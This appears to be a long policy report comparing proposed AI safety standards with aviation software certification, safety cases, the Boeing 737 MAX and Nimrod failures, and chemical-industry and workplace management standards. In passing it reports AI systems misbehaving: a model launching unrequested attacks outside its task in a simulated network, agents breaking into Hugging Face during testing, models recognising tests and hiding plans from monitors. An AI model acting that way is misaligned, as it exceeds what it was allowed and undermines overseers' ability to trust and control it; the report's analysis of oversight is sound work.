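The guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include red teaming, tests of agents, tests of what a model is inclined to do, and the interpretation of results. The institutes have, however, run a joint testing exercise on agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network, and its *International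 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Earlier in 2026, AISI reported a consensus that testers should evaluate whole systems as well as the models inside them, but no settled practice for doing so.

Without a standard, one tester can still make useful comparisons by giving two models the same task. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a fully simulated network. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

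Neither figure is a failure rate for real use, where the filters are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and treated the attack as harmless, in which case the test overstates the danger. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI had judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol overall, and a shared test showed a specific way in which Astra was several times worse. But both scores come from a single institute's test, so an error in the test could distort both.

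### When the test is wrong

OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified shows how long such errors can persist. The benchmark consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes automatic checks. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after professional programmers screened an earlier version for unfair problems. AI developers then quoted their models' scores on it for a year and a half.

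In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model's score could therefore be too low because of faulty checks or too high because of prior exposure. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

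A faulty safety test could do far more harm than a faulty coding test, because it could let a dangerous model through. Safety tests may also be harder to correct. Many people examined SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but publication also let the problems leak into training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to prevent this, but then fewer people can find the mistakes. A standard that specifies a set of questions would need a way to withdraw them within months instead of waiting for the usual five-yearly review.

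### Estimating what nobody can test

Engineers in other industries faced the same gap between what they could test and what they needed to know, and many of them turned to probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break a possible disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply. In an invented example, a plant loses its main cooling pump once in ten years, the backup fails to start one time in 100, and the operators fail to notice in time in one such case out of ten. The disaster then happens once in 10,000 years:

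1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year.

Records exist for each step, so nobody has to wait 10,000 years. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. A power network consists of generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. An AI system can also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing such a system to assessing a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

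The adapted method starts with features of the AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and tools. Assessors trace how each feature could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. Results from red teaming, benchmarks and other tests help them choose the bands. A workbook combines the assessments into a report card.

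This improves on a developer's bare assurance that a risk is low. An outsider can see which assumption the conclusion depends on and dispute it, and a good test result becomes one piece of evidence among several. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they widen quickly when analysts multiply them. If a path has three steps and each estimate covers a factor of ten, the answer covers a factor of 1,000, such as the range from one disaster every 20 years to one every 20,000 years.

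New kinds of harm have no failure records, so risk estimates come largely from expert judgement, which can vary widely. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers had been about right, but the managers decided when to launch. A standard that accepted estimated risks for AI would therefore have to specify who makes the estimates. It would also have to require them to record predictions about more frequent events, such as near misses, so that others could check their judgement before relying on it for rare ones.

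## Rules for how safety-critical systems are designed and argued to be safe

When nobody can measure how often a system will fail, engineers can still regulate how it is built. They do this mainly for software, because software fails differently from a pump. Pumps wear out at different times, so a spare pump helps, and records from thousands of pumps yield a failure rate. A program fails because someone made a mistake in the code or in the instructions for writing it, and a spare copy contains the same mistake. Standards for critical software therefore require work meant to prevent or catch mistakes, with more required where a failure would do more harm. The weak point in this reasoning is that nobody knows how many mistakes a given amount of work removes.

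### How DO-178C works

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US non-profit that writes aviation standards, and its European counterpart published it in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts conformity with DO-178C as sufficient to show that software meets the law, though makers may show this in other ways.

The process starts with a hazard assessment, which falls outside DO-178C itself. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and classify the worst result. That class determines the software's level, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet:

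| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | D | 26 | 2 |
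| No effect on safety | E | 0 | 0 |

Developers then trace every requirement down to code and tests. As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. The developers turn this into detailed requirements, such as how often the program reads the altitude. They link each detailed requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and to tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet. They also trace code back to requirements, and if a reviewer finds code that isn't linked to any requirement, the developers must remove or justify it.

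Level A software also needs an exacting form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has two conditions, so three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning). A warning that required ten conditions to hold at once would have 1,024 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests would meet the requirement.

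In an independent check, someone other than the author verifies the work, though that person may belong to the same company. The FAA or its delegates then review the plans, records and results.

None of this establishes that the requirements are safe. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, points out that DO-178C leaves safety analysis to other standards and concentrates on whether software does what its requirements specify. The paper cites some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code.

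### Whether such rules work

Aircraft software has an excellent safety record. Safety engineers often remark that no fatal airliner crash is known to have been caused by certified software failing to meet its requirements. But there have been close calls. In October 2008, a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent bursts of false data, and the flight control software responded by pitching the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators traced the response to a flaw in the algorithm's design that neither reviews nor tests had caught.

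Graydon and Holloway do not accept a good safety record as proof that the standards work, partly because careful companies might write safe software without them. Nobody has properly measured whether closer conformity goes with fewer accidents, and this would be hard because standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft might work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

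A 2014 workshop was, as far as its organisers knew, the first devoted to assessing these standards rigorously. The participants could not point to an agreed definition of what it means for a standard to work. A standard might make people justifiably more certain about how the software will behave, prevent particular known mistakes, keep incompetent firms out, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a better design. The difference matters in practice, because a standard that works through leverage will achieve little if the certifier is weak. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

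Even the individual techniques lack evidence. Graydon and Holloway found differing opinions about the coverage rule for level A software and little public data to settle them. The workshop produced sensible ideas for studies, such as planting faults in code and counting how many of them reviewers find, checking whether software built to higher levels has fewer dangerous faults, and asking assessors whether they interpret a requirement the same way. But companies are reluctant to release their fault records, and few professionals have time for a realistic experiment.

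Aviation's record is therefore evidence for its whole system of standards, experienced firms, certifiers and accident investigators. It does not show how much the standards contributed, so an AI industry that copied only the standards could not count on the same result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, showed that careful programming cannot fix every safety problem. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed it higher still, and the control column became lighter to pull than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

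Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could then activate it. Whenever the pilots countered it with the switches on their control columns, MCAS activated again after five seconds if the reading was still high.

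Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the failed sensor that could cause the movement. In a real failure, the sensor also set off a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and found the result catastrophic.

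Because of this classification, Boeing did not have to analyse in depth how individual faults could lead to an unintended activation, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. US rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so under a catastrophic rating Boeing could not have relied on one sensor.

Pilots did not know that MCAS could do this. In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the responsible FAA officials agreed without knowing that MCAS had been expanded to work at low speeds. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. On most MAX aircraft, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors also did not work, because the software enabled it only on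 aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of that procedure. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing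 all 157 people on board.

Outside review should have caught the error, but US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, and Boeing staff made many of the findings on the FAA's behalf. The House committee cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Boeing's certification documents had presented MCAS to reviewers in fragments rather than as a complete function.

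The hazard assessment was flawed, and it was not thoroughly reconsidered when the design changed. The inquiries did not blame a coding error, since MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. A higher software level would have brought more thorough testing of the wrong requirement. MCAS was also ordinary software that an engineer could have explained to a pilot in a few sentences, but it was opaque to pilots because nobody explained it. The developer of an AI agent whose workings are fully understandable could make the same error in hazard assessment by assuming that a busy operator will notice a mistake and correct it within seconds.

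### Safety cases

Some standards put the burden of proof on the maker more directly by requiring a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It commonly consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false, evidence, such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

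For instance, the maker of a delivery robot might claim that it will never hit a pedestrian at more than 6 kilometres an hour. The argument is that a separate speed limiter works even if the navigation software fails, and the evidence is a series of tests of the limiter. A critic can ask whether anyone tested the robot on a steep hill, a gap that a list of completed tasks would not have exposed so easily.

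UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. The maker must build a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and easily forgotten topics, and have it independently assessed. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. The maker must also choose measurements that would show, after release, whether a claim was false. If the robot's safety case assumes that its brakes hold on wet slopes, the maker should keep recording each time they fail to. These requirements suit learned systems better than a fixed list of tests, but a maker could still cover every listed topic with weak arguments.

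In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the decades-old design flaws behind the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems had presented the task as finished when over 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and over 30 per cent were unclassified. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to provide independent advice, but it approved the work without properly checking it.

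Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. She also saw little evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives, and Graydon and Holloway found the same lack of evidence for software standards.

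Defenders of safety cases reply that the format can include the search for counter-evidence. A standard can require the maker to list what would defeat each claim, such as the steep hill, and to keep unanswered doubts on the record. It can also give the job of attacking the case to someone who gains nothing from its approval. These requirements would have helped with the Nimrod, but QinetiQ's role shows that formally independent reviewers also need enough time and information, and the authority to stop the project.

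### Where learned models break the method

The gear warning is easy to trace because someone can write down exactly when it should sound. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, so developers train a model on examples instead. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could recognise tumours or traffic signs, so no line of it corresponds to a requirement such as recognising a child in a raincoat.

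The coverage tests also become nearly meaningless. A single photograph can make the computer run almost every line of the code, so testers can reach near-complete coverage and still know almost nothing about how the model handles other photographs. Retraining can change the model's behaviour without changing any code.

Putzer and Wozniak (2020) noted in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* that ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, did not define how to apply AI safely. They cite an analysis of 34 methods that ISO 26262 lists for developing units of software. Most could apply to machine learning, and seven needed adaptation. The methods that carry over include practices such as giving variables a starting value, which make the surrounding program more reliable but do not establish what the model has learned.

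Safety cases are also harder to make for AI systems. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that a classical safety case assumes a precise specification, known ways of failing, and a design that stays the same after approval. Developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and there may be no agreed right answer to score its output against. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, so that the system in use is no longer the one that was approved.

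### What newer standards put in its place

Newer standards for physical machines keep the older methods where they fit and add others around the AI model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to the simplest class. They need additional methods for the middle class, and no known methods are sufficient for the last. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been drafting a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

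One technique it discusses is to have a simpler, conventional system supervise the AI. The delivery robot's speed limiter is one such supervisor, and its makers can trace and test it by the old rules however the navigation model works. This is probably the most useful technique AI developers can borrow from functional safety, but it works only if someone can define unsafe actions in advance. A speed limit of 6 kilometres an hour is easy to enforce, but an agent with access to email and a bank account can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

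ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and partly replaces tracing code with tracing data. A carmaker works out what the AI component must do for the vehicle to be safe, then specifies what the training and test data must contain, such as pedestrians at night and in heavy rain. It analyses where the model falls short, adds safeguards, assembles all this into a safety argument, and monitors the system's performance on the road. An inspector can check whether the data include enough children in raincoats, but further tests are needed to check whether the model learned to recognise the children rather than the bright colour of their coats.

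### Safety cases for frontier AI

Unlike a self-driving car, a frontier model has no single defined task, but researchers have proposed safety cases for these models since at least 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that regulators set the risk limits, and give a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control purely as an illustration. No available test could show that today's models meet such a limit.

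Their ideas about evidence are more practical. Developers could train some models to always follow instructions and others to disregard them when the overseer seems inattentive. Examiners would then show their colleagues only cases in which all the models gave identical answers, and ask them to find the deceptive models by inspecting their internals. If the colleagues can't, the developer should not rely on the tools they used in a safety case. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because deception that arises by accident may look different from deception that researchers trained into a model.

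Lee and colleagues offer templates for safety arguments when there is no agreed right answer. The developer often argues by comparison, for example that a system for assessing government tenders is no worse than the current process. That is reasonable if the current process is good, but it may never have been certified. They also propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case, and that a registry keep every version so that an overseer can see what changed after an update.

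Most of this was theory until the summer of 2026. On 28 September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. The safety argument would therefore come earlier than in aviation, where an aircraft has to be shown to be safe before it carries passengers. The earlier timing is justified because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

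*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for arguing that a training run is safe. The documentation covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors detect trouble. Another member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new hole in the sandbox.

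The dissenting report is almost exactly what critics of the Nimrod safety case wanted. Some of the technical rules also address problems from the summer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and limit how often a model may recognise tests before the run has to stop. Tamper-proof storage protects existing transcripts, but would not by itself stop an agent from writing false entries.

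The September guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The people who can veto a model still work for the company that wants to use and release it, much like the Boeing employees who certified the MAX for the FAA.

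The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI later signed agreements with four independent assessors, on 16 November. Their work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

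Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about detection supports the rest, because finding no subversion in tests or internal use is weak evidence if a model can hide its plans. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

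## Standards for how organisations manage risk

A safety case covers one system in one use, whereas a management-system standard covers the organisation behind the system. The hope is that a well-run organisation will make fewer dangerous mistakes, even with systems that nobody foresaw when the standard was written. Researchers have tested this idea on thousands of factories in other industries, with conflicting results.

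### What the AI standards require

ISO and IEC published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Suppose a building firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and wants to meet the standard. Its senior managers must adopt a written AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Staff must assess the risks, such as a forged invoice that tricks the agent into paying a thief, and separately assess how the system could affect people outside the firm. They then choose controls, such as requiring a person to approve any payment above £5,000. The firm must justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. It must also audit itself at planned intervals and report the results to senior managers. When something goes wrong, staff must look for the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked.

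An outside certifier reads the firm's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the firm follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It covers the firm's management system, not the safety of the agent. For example, the certifier confirms that the firm has a sound process for setting a payment limit, but does not test the agent or decide whether £5,000 is a safe limit. The firm also chooses how much risk to accept, so two certified firms can accept very different amounts. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

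NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics but offers no certificate. Its four functions are to *govern* by setting policies and roles, *map* the context and possible harms, *measure* the risks, and *manage* them in order of priority. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk, except where catastrophic risks are present. In that case, it advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks, but nobody checks whether they follow this advice.

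Kierans and colleagues consider the framework a strong foundation and think US courts may already give it weight when deciding whether a developer was careless. They want the next version to require organisations to record how they dealt with safety problems and why they accepted particular trade-offs, so that they cannot comply just by completing a procedure.

Wasil and colleagues want more than better records. They point out that the designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that core damage can be expected less than once in 10,000 years. A management standard only requires a company to act on its risks, and showing that it has acted on some of them does not establish how much risk is left. The value of such standards therefore depends on whether companies that follow them cause less harm.

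### Responsible Care and pollution

The longest test of such standards comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, process safety and pollution.

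King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required actions rather than results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions the plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members started out dirtier than other firms and improved more slowly. Members improved no faster after the programme began than before it, while other firms began to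 improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it.

These comparisons could mislead because dirty firms had more reason to join, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method estimates the effect of membership using only firms that joined or left during the study, and few did.

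In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with the problem differently. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join the programme but has no other effect on the plant in question. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company that has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining then costs the company less, since it already has to make some of the required improvements. Its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, though nothing has changed there. If many such plants pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is probably the reason.

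They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. The typical plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that engineers in New Jersey do not pass on what they learn to colleagues in Louisiana. If they do, the estimate is unreliable, but neither study found any sign that the programme reduced pollution.

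### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found nearly the opposite for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They counted accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to hospital at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Member plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for which firms chose to join, they estimated that the programme had prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

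The economists' instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal air pollution rules covered. Firms with a high share had to cut pollution anyway, so joining cost them less. The economists argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does little to prevent explosions or falls. That is plausible, though a firm that rebuilds part of a plant to meet air rules might also replace some unsafe machinery.

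The size of the effect is doubtful. The estimated effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak threshold, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The main estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without the programme, members would have had 6.7 accidents per 100 plants a year involving process failures or breaches of related safety rules, but only 4.3 accidents of all kinds, even though the second figure should include the first. The study is some evidence that the programme prevented accidents, but the figure of 69 per cent deserves little weight.

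Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the firm money, and managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If this is right, management standards work best where a company already has its own reasons to avoid the harm. An AI developer has a strong reason to stop its agents from wrecking its own network, but a weaker one to stop a customer from using its model to make a weapon, because it would suffer only a small part of the harm.

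### Certificates for workplace safety

The evidence for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is more encouraging. The standard was the basis for today's ISO 45001 and, unlike the early Responsible Care programme, required an outside audit. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

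Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. The study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose injuries at a certified factory fall from ten a year to seven, while those at its match fall from ten to nine. The method attributes two of the three avoided injuries to certification, because the third would probably have been avoided anyway. By this method, certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 per cent.

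That is probably the best evidence that a management standard can make an organisation safer, but it is not conclusive. A factory might hire a safety-minded manager who both applies for the certificate and makes the factory safer in other ways. Employers also report the injuries themselves, and certification could change how carefully they count them.

For AI, it matters whether such standards still help when operations are complex and tightly coupled. Normal accident theory gives a reason to doubt this, because written rules may not fit the unexpected combinations of failures that cause accidents in such systems. The rival high reliability theory holds that organisations can prevent these accidents if they prioritise safety and control their processes closely. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) tested the two theories on 211 certified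 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. It used an event study, which compares each firm's performance around the time of certification with the performance expected without it. This method controls for steady differences between firms, but not for other changes a firm makes at the same time.

Safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved more than expected, and the gains were larger in more complex and tightly coupled firms. These results favour high reliability theory, but the measures were indirect. Lo and colleagues treated heavy research spending and reliance on labour as signs of complexity, and judged coupling by the level and volatility of inventory. A factory with little inventory has less time to recover from a delay, but still far more than the operator of a thousand AI agents.

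### Why fewer injuries need not mean fewer disasters

On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. In a survey of Transocean crew weeks earlier, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite, 46 per cent felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

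Gloves, handrails and tidy decks prevent most everyday injuries, but they do not stop gas from rising through a badly sealed well. BP had made the same mistake at Texas City five years earlier. The workplace certification study mainly measures common injuries, so we cannot assume its 20 per cent figure applies to explosions. The accident study is more relevant, but most of the accidents it covers killed nobody. An AI developer could likewise use a management system to reduce offensive or mistaken answers from its chatbot, which are easy to count, without making an agent any less likely to escape the developer's control.

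A presidential commission on the spill recommended that the offshore drilling industry set up a self-regulation programme modelled on Responsible Care. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had yet shown that such a programme reduced accidents.

### What frontier developers promise

Frontier developers have safety policies that play a similar role to these standards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes what these policies have in common. A company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. It commits to testing for them and, if a model has one, to adding safeguards or stopping. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security before continuing work on any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these policies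 address specific catastrophic dangers, but each company writes its own.

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for managing AI risk, and others joined later. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by independent experts, found that twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, but that most efforts to manage this risk remained voluntary.

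Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, groups the criticisms into three: the policies are too vague, cover too few risks, and are hard for outsiders to verify. OpenAI's policy, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. He proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous ability down into the smaller skills a model would need first, so that every developer could test for the same things and warn of danger earlier. This would make the policies easier to compare, but a model might develop a dangerous ability through skills that the standards bodies had not listed.

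SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed twelve companies' policies in late 2025 against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified which abilities would make it pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the companies could have improved considerably without inventing new practices. Because SaferAI judged documents, a low score does not prove that a company behaves dangerously.

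In 2025, researchers led by Jennifer Wang assessed how far 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, counting only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over half. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than their scores suggest, but outsiders cannot confirm this unless the companies publish their safeguards.

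Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, a level that required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. The company replied that this requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No outside body interprets the policy, so OpenAI could settle the question in its own favour.

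### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the clearest promise of this kind in its first policy, from 2023, which said the company would pause the training of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the revision, it would consider delaying a dangerous model only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it promised to publish a plan of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

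Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, particularly security against the most capable states, and governments had been slow to act. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

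Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, approved of the emphasis on public reporting but thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without triggering a warning. Other critics thought the company was abandoning a promise just as it was becoming hard to keep.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, because another company may take the lead if one pauses. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a safety promise does little good if a company drops it under the pressure it was meant to withstand. The argument better supports rules that bind every developer at once, whether by law or through something like the joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Uncertain test results are a weaker reason for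 dropping the pledge, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to be cautious.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not prevent the policy change, because a certified company may revise its policies as long as it follows its procedure for doing so. NIST's framework advises stopping when there is a catastrophic risk, but a company can ignore that advice without losing anything.

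### When certification becomes a ritual

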